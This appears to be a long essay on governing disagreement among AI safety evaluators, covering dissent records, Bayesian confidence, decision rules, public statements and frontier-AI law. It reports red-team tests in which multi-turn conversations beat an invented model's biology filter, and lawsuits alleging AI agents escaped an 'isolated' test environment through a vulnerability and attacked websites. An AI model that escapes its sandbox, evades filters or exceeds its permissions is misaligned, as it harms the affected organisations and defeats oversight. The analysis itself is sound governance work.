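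A confidential file protects a dissenter only if it is accurate. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, allowed the partners in charge of an audit to overrule the firm's accounting specialists. One specialist, Carl Bass, objected to some of Enron's accounting before the company collapsed in 2001. Evidence that emerged in 2002 showed that the audit team's memos had recorded his group's agreement when he had not given it. The team was entitled to overrule Bass, but by misreporting his view it hid the disagreement. A reviewer should therefore see and sign the final record of their own position.

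Large companies often need several audit firms, each covering a different subsidiary. Under the international standard for these audits, ISA 600 (Revised), the lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole opinion and generally can't refer to the other firms in its report. American rules also let the lead auditor divide responsibility with another firm, if the report discloses which part the other firm audited.

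Dividing responsibility among evaluators suits AI better for now, because no evaluator sees everything. For example, SecureBio and METR reviewed different parts of Anthropic's August risk report. Saying that "outside evaluators reviewed our risk report" would suggest that each had reviewed all of it. Listing which parts each evaluator reviewed would be more accurate and would also show any part that nobody had reviewed.

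### The danger of forced agreement

A developer hires several reviewers partly because each may notice something the others miss. Reviewers who know they must agree may copy each other, and three matching verdicts may then contain little more information than one. Grand Gulf's requirement that its reviewers be unanimous may have had this effect, since the member who objected had voted for Green eight days earlier.

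Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as population densities and crime figures. Each student answered every question five times. When students could see other people's estimates, their answers moved closer together without the group becoming more accurate, and the students grew more confident.

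Other experiments have found that influence can help. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017), more than 1,300 people made estimates online. Groups became more accurate when everyone had the same number of contacts, partly because the least accurate people changed their answers most. When one person was connected to everyone else, the group drifted towards that person's answer, whether or not it was right. A developer can easily end up in this central position, because every evaluator reads its draft.

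Discussion may help more than seeing other people's answers. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five. The average of the answers agreed by four groups was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers.

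The participants in these experiments were answering questions with known answers and weren't hoping for more work from the person asking. The experiments therefore can't show how an evaluator will behave towards a developer it depends on for access. They do suggest that discussion is useful if people form their own views first, and that no one should dominate it.

Reviewers should write down their findings separately before they talk, as the team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case did. They can then compare definitions and facts, such as which build they tested and what counted as a success, but nobody should ask them to agree on a verdict. If a reviewer changes their mind, the record should keep the first version and give the reason for the change. Learning that the filter was off is a good reason. A reviewer who can't give a good reason may have changed their mind only because they were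 outnumbered.

The definitions reviewers agree on can affect the verdict. A developer could lower Larch's reported failure rate by persuading everyone to count only complete instructions as dangerous help. Where possible, reviewers should settle definitions before they see results, and any reviewer who dislikes the shared definition should be free to publish a second count using their own.

### The Larch disagreement from start to finish

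The internal team got dangerous help from Larch in 4 of 50 attempts, and the outside team did in 11 of 50. Suppose each team wrote down its results and what it thought of them before seeing the other team's. The steps that follow are also invented.

The teams confirm that they tested the same build and agree on what counts as dangerous help. A third person grades all 100 transcripts without knowing which team produced them, and rejects one of the outside team's successes as too vague. The transcripts also show that the internal team always sent a single message, while the outside team used longer conversations for 30 of its 50 attempts. The outside team succeeded in 8 of those 30 conversations and in 2 of its 20 single-message attempts. Its 10% success rate for single messages is close to the internal team's 8%.

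These numbers are small, so the teams plan a joint test. The executive responsible for the release agrees in advance that the developer will improve the filter if more than 10% of longer conversations succeed. Each team then runs 100 single messages and 100 conversations. Together they succeed with 17 of 200 single messages (8.5%) and 52 of 200 conversations (26%). The developer changes the filter to read whole conversations instead of one message at a time. When the teams repeat the test, they succeed with 16 single messages (8%) and 14 conversations (7%), again out of 200 each.

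They now agree on the numbers but not on the release. The outside team points out that a 7% success rate gives someone who makes 20 independent attempts about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.77

The internal team replies that the developer suspends accounts after three blocked requests, so few people will get 20 attempts. The outside team thinks they will open new accounts. The executive decides to release the model, and the record looks like this:

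| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| First findings | Internal team: 4 of 50. Outside team: 11 of 50. Both original reports attached. |
| Cause of the difference | Mainly longer conversations, which the internal team had not tried. One success too vague to count. |
| Corrected claim | Old: "Our filter blocks nearly all dangerous biology requests." New: "In tests of the release build, 8% of single-message attempts and 7% of longer conversations obtained dangerous help." |
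| Safeguard changed | The filter now reads whole conversations. Both teams retested it. |
| Internal team's verdict | "Low risk. Suspensions will stop most people before they get several useful answers." |
| Outside team's verdict | "Moderate risk. Do not release until the developer can stop suspended users from returning." |
| Decision | Release, by the named executive, over the outside team's objection. |
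| Reply to the objection | "A novice needs many correct answers in a row. New accounts require a verified phone number, which will slow returning users." |
| Reopen the decision if | The filter or build changes, or more than 5% of suspended users return within a month. |

The executive may be wrong about the phone numbers, since people can buy more. But the outside team's "moderate" rating is still in the file, and both teams can check something in the reply. If the suspension log shows after a month that 12% of suspended users have come back, the executive has already agreed to a new review, so the outside team doesn't have to argue for one.

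## How much confidence is left when reviewers disagree

Larch's executive released the model with two verdicts on file, "low risk" from the internal team and "moderate risk" from the outside team. Someone who reads that file later will want to know how much to believe the top-level claim, that Larch gives novices no significant help towards a biological weapon. An objection can barely reduce confidence in a safety case or leave almost none, depending on which part of the case it concerns and how often the reviewer objects to true claims.

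### Which part of the case the objection concerns

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as a transcript in which Larch gives a novice working instructions. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt a claim that may still be true, such as the discovery that the engineers tested the wrong build. A claim can survive an undercutting defeater if other evidence supports it. For example, METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research, even though it found the company's evidence inadequate.

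*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example from ordinary software, in which engineers want to show that a program contains no leftover code that should never run. Testing makes them 95% confident, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, makes them 90% confident. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so the engineers can be 99.5% confident. If a reviewer persuaded them to discard the static analysis, their confidence would fall only to 95%.

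The result depends heavily on the two methods being independent. If the engineers are only 90% sure of that, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%. This seems too low, because the engineers had 95% from testing alone and could always ignore the static analysis.

Subclaims can also support a main claim in other ways. Bloomfield and Rushby apply several formulas to three subclaims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence. The first column of figures below shows their results. The second shows the results of the same formulas after a hypothetical objection lowers confidence in the first subclaim from 90% to 72%.

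| How the subclaims support the main claim | Before the objection | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Each supports the whole claim, and they fail independently | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but they overlap completely | 90% | 85% |
| Each covers a separate and equal share of the risk | 85% | 79% |
| Each step works only if the earlier steps worked | 76% | 61% |
| The claim needs all three, and they fail in the least favourable combination | 55% | 37% |

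The same objection costs half a percentage point in the first row and 18 points in the last.

Everything else in Larch's case depends on the rule that a novice needs many correct answers in a row. If a reviewer showed that a single answer could be enough, the filter results and the suspension log would no longer support the top-level claim, however carefully the engineers had collected them. The outside team objected to the suspensions instead. Doubt about the suspensions was also damaging, because the filter alone would not stop someone who kept trying.

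Reviewers can find the parts of an argument that its conclusion most depends on by removing each one in turn and checking whether the conclusion still follows. They can also ask the developer which parts it considers weakest, ideally after making their own list, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends.

Adding another line of evidence usually increases confidence, but not always. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, modelled an idealised safety system and found that a second, different line of argument could cut doubt to a third. In some versions of the model, though, a second line that entirely supported the claim reduced confidence. This might happen if a second test finds no faults at all and people suspect that the scoring tool is broken. If the first test used the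 same tool, they would then doubt both results. Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems.

### Defeaters that nobody has resolved

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out a stricter approach, in which developers search systematically for defeaters and record how they answered each one. The aim is a level of confidence that credible new information would not overturn. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats probability as only one of four ways to assess a case, along with checking its logic, having people argue against it, and examining the remaining risks.

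Under this approach, an unresolved defeater leaves a claim and every higher claim that depends on it unsupported, even if there is favourable evidence about something else. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a template for arguing that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. If a reviewer raises a defeater against one subclaim, the developer has to refute it, change the model or the argument, or openly accept it as a residual doubt after assessing the risk.

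That is the right way to treat an objection such as "some of Larch's traffic never reaches the filter", which nobody should average with nineteen good test results. Treating every small doubt that way would be absurd, so Bloomfield and Rushby let developers leave doubts unresolved if their combined risk is small enough. In their example, ten minor warnings from an automated code checker might be acceptable, but a hundred would not.

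Developers also need to record the objections they dismiss. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, with its rationale, assumptions and possible impact. The rationale matters most for dismissed defeaters, because it lets later reviewers check the reasoning. The record also helps to expose weak objections that a developer included only because they were easy to answer. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering a defeater should restore the original confidence or raise it further. If it raised confidence every time, a developer could improve its score by inventing easy objections.

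### Objections to putting numbers on confidence

Long arguments get low scores when the confidence in each component is multiplied together. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the cyber case with only seven components, which argued that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. To be 95% confident in the fragment, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. A complete safety case has many more components. A thorough developer who lists more of the assumptions would also get a lower score than a careless one.

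Overall confidence can depend as much on the choice of formula as on the evidence. The fragment has three main steps: detecting the attack, revising the safety case and removing the model. With illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% in these steps, multiplication gives an overall confidence of 22%, while adding up the doubts leaves zero because they total more than 100%. Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed both formulas but no longer recommend either for general use. They consider multiplication correct for this fragment because each step depends on the one before.

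In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve such techniques for NASA and found little evidence that any of them gave trustworthy results. Most proposers had shown only that their technique produced a plausible answer in one example. Graydon and Holloway altered such examples and got implausible answers from nine of the twelve techniques. In one example, lowering confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.01% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

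Averages can hide a serious problem in the same way. If a developer is 95% confident in nineteen subclaims and 5% confident in the twentieth, the average is still 90.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that nobody using their method would calculate this average, because reviewers would already have rejected the case as unsound. That is a good answer if all the reviewers can see that the twentieth subclaim is weak, but it helps less when only one of them thinks so.

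The numbers in the formulas are also subjective. Barrett and colleagues tried to make them more repeatable by asking 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold up. The copies saw summaries of one another's answers and could revise their own over several rounds. They put seven of the defeaters between 62% and 73%, and ten repeats gave similar figures. But copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement shows that the method is repeatable, not that it is accurate. In a separate test on 100 forecasting questions, the copies tended to disagree more on questions they got wrong, though the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

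Avoiding numbers has its own dangers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which Bloomfield and Rushby say contributed to the failure. They also cite the space shuttle Challenger as an example of the danger of relying on numbers, because managers trusted numerical estimates that made a disaster look very unlikely even though engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

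Numbers are most useful for comparing objections and exposing unstated assumptions. The probabilities in the rest of this section are invented for those purposes. They would be a poor basis for telling the public that a model is "95% safe".

### One dissent and two agreements

Suppose people start out 90% confident in a safety claim. A reviewer dissents from 20% of true claims and 70% of false ones. The reviewer now dissents from this one.

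Imagine 1,000 claims like it, of which 900 are true and 100 are false. The reviewer would dissent from 180 of the true claims and 70 of the false ones. Of the 250 claims that drew a dissent, 180 would be true, so confidence should fall to 72%. This is an application of Bayes's rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(true | dissent) = (0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.72

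The claim is still more likely to be true than false, but the doubt has almost tripled, from 10% to 28%. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that shows how this affects risk. If P is the probability that the safety argument is correct, the overall risk is:

risk = P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is not)

Suppose Larch would have a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a disaster each year if the argument is correct, and a one-in-a-thousand chance if it isn't. With 90% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000. With 72% confidence, it is about 1 in 3,600. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so even a modest loss of confidence can greatly increase it.

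Now suppose two more reviewers, with the same error rates, examine the claim independently and agree with it. Odds make the calculation easier. The starting odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the claim. A dissent multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.7, and an agreement multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.3:

9 × (0.2 ÷ 0.7) × (0.8 ÷ 0.3) × (0.8 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 18.3

Odds of 18.3 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 95%, slightly higher than before anyone reviewed the claim. But if the second agreeing reviewer merely repeated the first, only one agreement counts, and the odds are 6.9 to 1, or about 87%, which is lower than before the reviews. An outsider would see the same two-to-one vote in both cases, so a developer that wants credit for two agreements has to show that the reviewers worked separately.

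The answer also depends on the reviewer's record. Someone who dissents from 60% of true claims and 70% of false ones objects to most claims, whether true or false, so their dissent would lower confidence only from 90% to about 89%. To justify dismissing a critic as that kind of reviewer, a developer would need a list of the critic's past objections that turned out to be wrong, and it may take years to learn whether some safety claims were true.

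People should use these rates only when they can't examine a reviewer's reasons. If the outside team produces a transcript of Larch giving dangerous instructions, the executive should read the transcript, and the team's past error rate hardly matters. A dissent backed by a weak reason should also count for less than one given without a reason. Publishing the reasons with the verdict lets readers make this adjustment themselves.

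### How a veto changes the meaning of silence

If a reviewer who is free to publish agrees with the claim, confidence in it rises from 90% (odds of 9:1) to 96% (odds of 24:1).

Suppose instead that the developer can block publication and would suppress half of all dissents. Readers know about this arrangement, and they see no published dissent. If the claim is true, this happens 90% of the time: 80% because the reviewer agreed and 10% because the developer suppressed a dissent. If the claim is false, it happens 65% of the time, made up of 30% and 35%. The new odds are:

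9 × (0.90 ÷ 0.65) ≈ 12.5

That is a probability of about 93%, so the veto halves the six-point gain even though the reviewer may have agreed. If the developer suppressed every dissent, readers would learn nothing from silence and should stay at 90%.

The developer knows whether it has suppressed a dissent. If it has, its own confidence should be 72%, while a careful outsider would reasonably be 93% confident. An executive who then tells the public "no reviewer has published an objection" would be telling the truth, but would leave listeners much more confident than the executive should be.

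This calculation assumes that readers can't distinguish a suppressed dissent from an agreement. If reviewers always published their agreements and announced each review in advance, readers could infer the dissent from a missing report, and their confidence would also fall to 72%.

### Combining three verdicts into one decision

An executive with several verdicts has to decide whether to release the model. Four possible rules are:

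- *Majority:* block the release if at least two of the three reviewers dissent.
- *Average:* score each verdict 0 for agreement, 1 for a mild objection and 3 for a serious one, and block the release if the average is 1 or more.
- *Most cautious reviewer:* block the release if anyone dissents, which gives every reviewer a veto.
- *Single veto-holder:* let one named reviewer decide and treat the other two as advisers.

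The table compares the mistakes each rule would make if there were three independent reviewers with the same invented error rates as before. For the average, it assumes that reviewers raise serious objections to 5% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and that their other dissents are mild.

| Rule | Blocks a release when the claim is true | Allows a release when the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
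| Majority | 10% | 22% |
| Average | 15% | 19% |
| Most cautious reviewer | 49% | 3% |
| Single veto-holder | 20% | 30% |

With these figures, the single veto-holder makes both kinds of mistake more often than the majority, because the rule ignores two of the three verdicts. The rule makes more sense if one reviewer knows much more than the others, for example if the question is about pathogens and only one reviewer is a biologist.

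Whether to follow the majority or the most cautious reviewer depends on how bad each mistake would be. Out of 1,000 claims, 900 of them true, following the most cautious reviewer would block about 346 more releases with true claims and about 19 more with false ones than following the majority would. It is the better rule if wrongly allowing a release is more than about 18 times as bad as wrongly blocking one. That seems likely when the danger is a biological weapon and a blocked release means two more weeks of testing, but it is much less obvious when the concern is that a chatbot flatters people.

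Averaging the scores lets one very worried reviewer outweigh two who see no problem, while a majority vote would not. Under this scoring, one serious objection is enough to block a release among three reviewers, but it is too diluted to do so among four. A developer could weaken the rule by adding reviewers it expects to agree with it.

These advantages disappear if the reviewers copy one another, because every rule would then wrongly block 20% of releases and wrongly allow 30%. The most cautious rule, under which any objection stops a launch, may also lead reviewers to keep their smaller doubts to themselves and a developer to avoid hiring people who object often. The error rates in the table would then no longer apply.

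### How open disagreement affects public trust

Developers may worry that publishing a dissent will make the public trust them less. Studies of science and medicine suggest that people react to open disagreement, but not always for good reasons.

*The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports an experiment and two replications in which people read a scientist's claim and then someone else's disagreement. The critics varied in whether they had expertise in the subject and whether they had a vested interest. In all three samples, people trusted the scientist more and found the claim more believable when the critic lacked relevant expertise. Vested interests mattered much less. They affected students' belief in the claim but not their trust in the scientist, and they had little effect in the other two samples. If readers treat AI evaluators the same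 way, many will consider whether a critic has relevant expertise, such as in biology, but overlook who pays the critic.

Discovering that experts were wrong can have a larger effect. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* used real statements that scientists had made during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a pretest, people who saw mostly incorrect statements trusted science less than people who saw mostly correct ones, by 0.74 standard deviations (95% interval 0.36 to 1.12). The main experiment, with unvaccinated adults aged 18 to 59, found no evidence that trust affected their health intentions. The study examined scientists' mistakes rather than their disagreements, so it is only indirect evidence about dissent.

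In March 2021, European health authorities disagreed publicly about AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Most European governments suspended it after reports of rare blood clots, and on 18 March the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assured the public that it was safe. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* links the suspension to a rise of 4 percentage points in vaccine hesitancy the following week (p = 0.038), most of which soon disappeared. *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) compares people in and around Luxembourg who answered a survey before and after the EMA's statement. Willingness to get vaccinated had been falling sharply before the statement and recovered substantially after it. Most countries resumed using the vaccine immediately after the statement, so the study can't show how much of the recovery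 was due to the statement itself.

Other influences on vaccine hesitancy were probably larger than the AstraZeneca controversy. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* used a survey of more than 35,000 people in 28 European countries, taken between 12 February and 28 March 2021. It found that hesitancy had been growing since the vaccines first became available and that the controversy contributed relatively little to it. None of these vaccine studies was a controlled experiment, and other news during the same weeks may also have influenced people.

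Distrust of one organisation doesn't necessarily spread to others. *Differentiated trust* cites a 2025 survey of 2,716 American parents, in which 81% of those sceptical of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention still trusted their child's doctor. People who stop believing an AI developer might also keep believing an evaluator that had publicly disagreed with it.

A loss of public trust is different from a loss of warranted confidence, which is the confidence the evidence justifies. If Larch's developer publishes an objection along with test results that fully answer it, some readers may remember only the objection. Trust would then fall even though the safety case was no weaker. If the developer suppresses a sound objection, trust stays high, although anyone who knows about the objection should be less confident. A developer that judged its disclosures only by their effect on trust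 would therefore learn to suppress objections.

*Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* lists experts' refusal to acknowledge mistakes and their conflicts of interest among the conditions that can justify the public in rejecting their claims. Both are relevant to a company that assesses its own product. Publishing a reviewer's dissent with a proper answer addresses the first, but the conflict of interest remains because the company still profits from the release.

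These studies tested reactions to scientists and health authorities, not AI developers, and the difference may matter. People deciding on a vaccine were making a choice about their own bodies, and most had a doctor they could ask, whereas someone reading about Larch usually has no decision to make that day and no expert to consult. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes comprehensive comparisons of expert and public risk perception as relatively rare. The 4-point rise in vaccine hesitancy therefore can't be used to predict how many users a developer would lose by publishing a reviewer's dissent.

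## Keeping public statements in line with the evidence

Larch's developer is about to announce the release, and the press officer has drafted this sentence: "Independent experts have tested Larch, and our filter stops people from using it to make biological weapons." An outside team did test Larch, and the filter does stop most dangerous requests. But the team rated the risk moderate and advised against the release, and readers of the draft would assume the team was satisfied.

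### Checking a sentence before publication

The press officer should split the draft into separate claims and look up each one in the claim register. If a claim has no entry, someone has to supply evidence for it or remove it from the draft.

| Words in the draft | What the register contains | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| "Independent experts have tested Larch" | One outside team tested the release build and opposed the release | Give the team's verdict |
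| "our filter stops people" | 30 of 400 attempts obtained dangerous help | Give the failure rate |
| "from using it to make biological weapons" | The tests counted dangerous answers, not weapons | Describe what the tests measured |

A corrected statement could read:

> "In tests of the version we are releasing, our staff and an outside team got dangerous biology help in 30 of 400 attempts. We suspend accounts after three blocked requests and consider the remaining risk low. The outside team considers it moderate and advised us not to release Larch until we can stop suspended users from returning."

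This is more than three times as long as the draft, and few journalists would print all of it. In an interview, the spokesperson could say, "Our filter stops most dangerous requests but not all, and an outside team thinks we should have waited." That version leaves out the figures but keeps the two most important facts.

The owner of the filter claim should then check the facts and conditions. The dissenting reviewer should read any part of the statement about outside testing and be able to correct any description of their view, but not veto the rest. It helps to ask the reviewer what a reader would wrongly believe after reading it. "Independent experts have tested Larch" is true and has an entry in the register, so only someone thinking about its effect on readers would object to it. Lawyers usually read a statement last. If they delete a condition, the sentence should go back to the claim's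 owner.

The statement also needs a date or event that forces a correction. The executive has already listed the events that would reopen the release decision, such as a new build. If one of them happens, the developer should correct "we consider the remaining risk low" wherever it has used those words. A fixed date, perhaps three months away, is a useful backup because people may not notice the event. For example, Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its biology filters were not being applied to its contractors' traffic.

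A developer can check a live interview only afterwards, from the transcript, and the same goes for posts that executives write themselves. In autumn 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces. Listing what Anthropic had done for safety in the past year, Amodei wrote, "We have very strong biological safeguards on our models." For several months of that year, Anthropic's contractors had been using the models without the filters. Anthropic had already closed and disclosed the gap, so this was hardly concealment, and the sentence is probably fair for nearly all customers. But "our models" covers every way of accessing them, and a register of those access routes would have prompted Amodei to add "for customers".

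Each promise also needs someone responsible for keeping it. Before OpenAI promised evaluators employee-like access, someone could have asked who would provide it and whether it included the company's internal messages.

### The auditor's duty to read

Financial auditors already do something similar. A company's annual report contains its accounts and many pages managers have written about the business. Under International Standard on Auditing 720 (Revised), auditors must read those pages and consider whether they conflict with the accounts or with anything learned during the audit. Suppose the chairman's letter describes falling debt but the accounts show that debt rose. The auditor asks the managers to correct the letter and, if they refuse, goes to the board. If the board also refuses, the auditor can use the audit report to describe the error, or can resign.

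Auditors don't have to verify the other pages, and they must make this clear in their report. The duty takes little work because it is mostly reading, and they already know the accounts.

An external evaluator could accept the same duty for AI. It would read the system card, risk report and launch announcement before they were published, flag anything that conflicted with its findings, and have the right to publish any conflict the developer did not correct. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no such arrangement and did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

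Developers shouldn't copy the standard exactly, because it covers only the annual report. It doesn't cover preliminary announcements of results, documents that offer shares to investors, or interviews. AI safety claims reach most people through announcements and interviews, so an evaluator's duty should cover at least the launch announcement. The evaluator should also list which documents it read and make clear that it is not endorsing them. Otherwise the developer could present a quick reading as a review.

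### What the law requires

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it; for the larger companies, none about compliance with their own frameworks |
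| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers above $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | An independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it | A report to the EU's AI Office on each of their most capable models, normally with testing by independent evaluators |
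| US securities law | Companies that sell shares or other securities | No false statements of important facts, and no half-truths |

SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies most directly to the kind of sentence Larch's press officer drafted. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Those kinds include expert-level help with a biological weapon and cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. The ban would not cover a false claim that a chatbot never flatters its users, though other consumer laws might.

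The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a statement that a spokesperson sincerely believed but never checked might not qualify. A record of the publication check would probably help a developer show that a mistaken statement was reasonable. Legislators added the exemption in late amendments and cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law sets the maximum at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

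According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), SB 53 also requires large developers to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose any involvement by third-party evaluators. They must send the state their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. California can therefore compare some of what a company reports privately with what it tells the public.

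The duty to report incidents is narrow. Losing control of a model generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, because legislators limited some categories to cases of actual harm. In July 2026 KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

Fines under New York's RAISE Act can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced that the state's attorney general could sue over false statements as well as missing reports. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Auditors can find false statements that nobody outside the company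 had reason to doubt, provided they read the public statements as well as the internal files.

Companies that sign the EU code must explain to the AI Office, before selling a model in the EU, why they consider its risks acceptable. They must also have independent evaluators test the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Their report to the AI Office should include any available reports from those evaluators, or the reason none took part. The public may see only a summary, so officials are better placed than journalists to notice when a company changes an evaluator's finding in a press release. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission's requests for information.

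US securities law is much older and covers AI companies as it does any other business. Rule 10b-5 prohibits false statements of material fact and half-truths, which mislead because of what they leave out. An investor who sues under it has to show that the company acted deliberately or recklessly. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the documents a company files to sell new shares, is stricter because investors don't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone.

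### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He sued under the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the state, the company spent weeks missing or ignoring signs that its agents had left the test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked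 websites* (2026), these include the Preparedness Framework's call for continuous monitoring.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and of answering subpoenas mainly with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

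OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state disputes this and points to an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government health statistics portal in June. In a statement, OpenAI said its actions since July included publishing a technical report, commissioning an independent one and notifying affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also complained that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer has found.

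No court has ruled on these allegations. The state makes them "based on information and belief", which means it believes them but does not claim to have witnessed everything. If the state has reported OpenAI's admission correctly, the figure of 80 is among the best-supported parts of the complaint. Headwaters Wire points out a slight discrepancy, however, as the complaint uses "over 80" and the attorney general's press release uses "at least 80".

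The gap between the 80 incidents OpenAI counted and the 27 it disclosed could have an innocent explanation. OpenAI may have published only the incidents that affected outsiders, or it may have finished counting after it made the disclosures. It made a false statement if it knew of 80 and described the 27 as everything it had found. If it called them examples, readers had to guess how many more there were. Comparing the two lists, with a date and a definition of "lost control" for each, would probably settle the question quickly.

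The word "isolated" is a clearer problem. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI about the "isolated" environment in which it had been testing agents without their usual cybersecurity filters. They complained that OpenAI had never confirmed that the environment was isolated, and the agents escaped through a software vulnerability. OpenAI's staff may well have believed the description, but "isolated" is a claim that a safeguard works, and like any other such claim it needed an owner and a recent test.

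Some apparent conflicts in the case are probably harmless. OpenAI said the July incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. The two companies have different customers, so both statements can be true. OpenAI could have prevented the confusion by writing "our customers' data".

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. A settlement before trial could keep much of that account private.

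Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. At a news conference reported by Fortune (2026), the state's attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* quotes an allegation that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more than a week to test GPT-4o. The attorney general claims personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements but only information and belief about everything else, as is usually the case for outsiders comparing safety claims.

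### Which framework a company has promised to follow

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception and sabotage, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

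Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI rejected the allegation. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods. Its indirect tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could do so.

OpenAI may have intended that meaning from the start. But a company that interprets an ambiguous rule when a model is ready to launch has a strong incentive to choose the looser reading, and outsiders can't tell whether that incentive affected its choice. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by publishing its interpretation before a model's launch depended on it.

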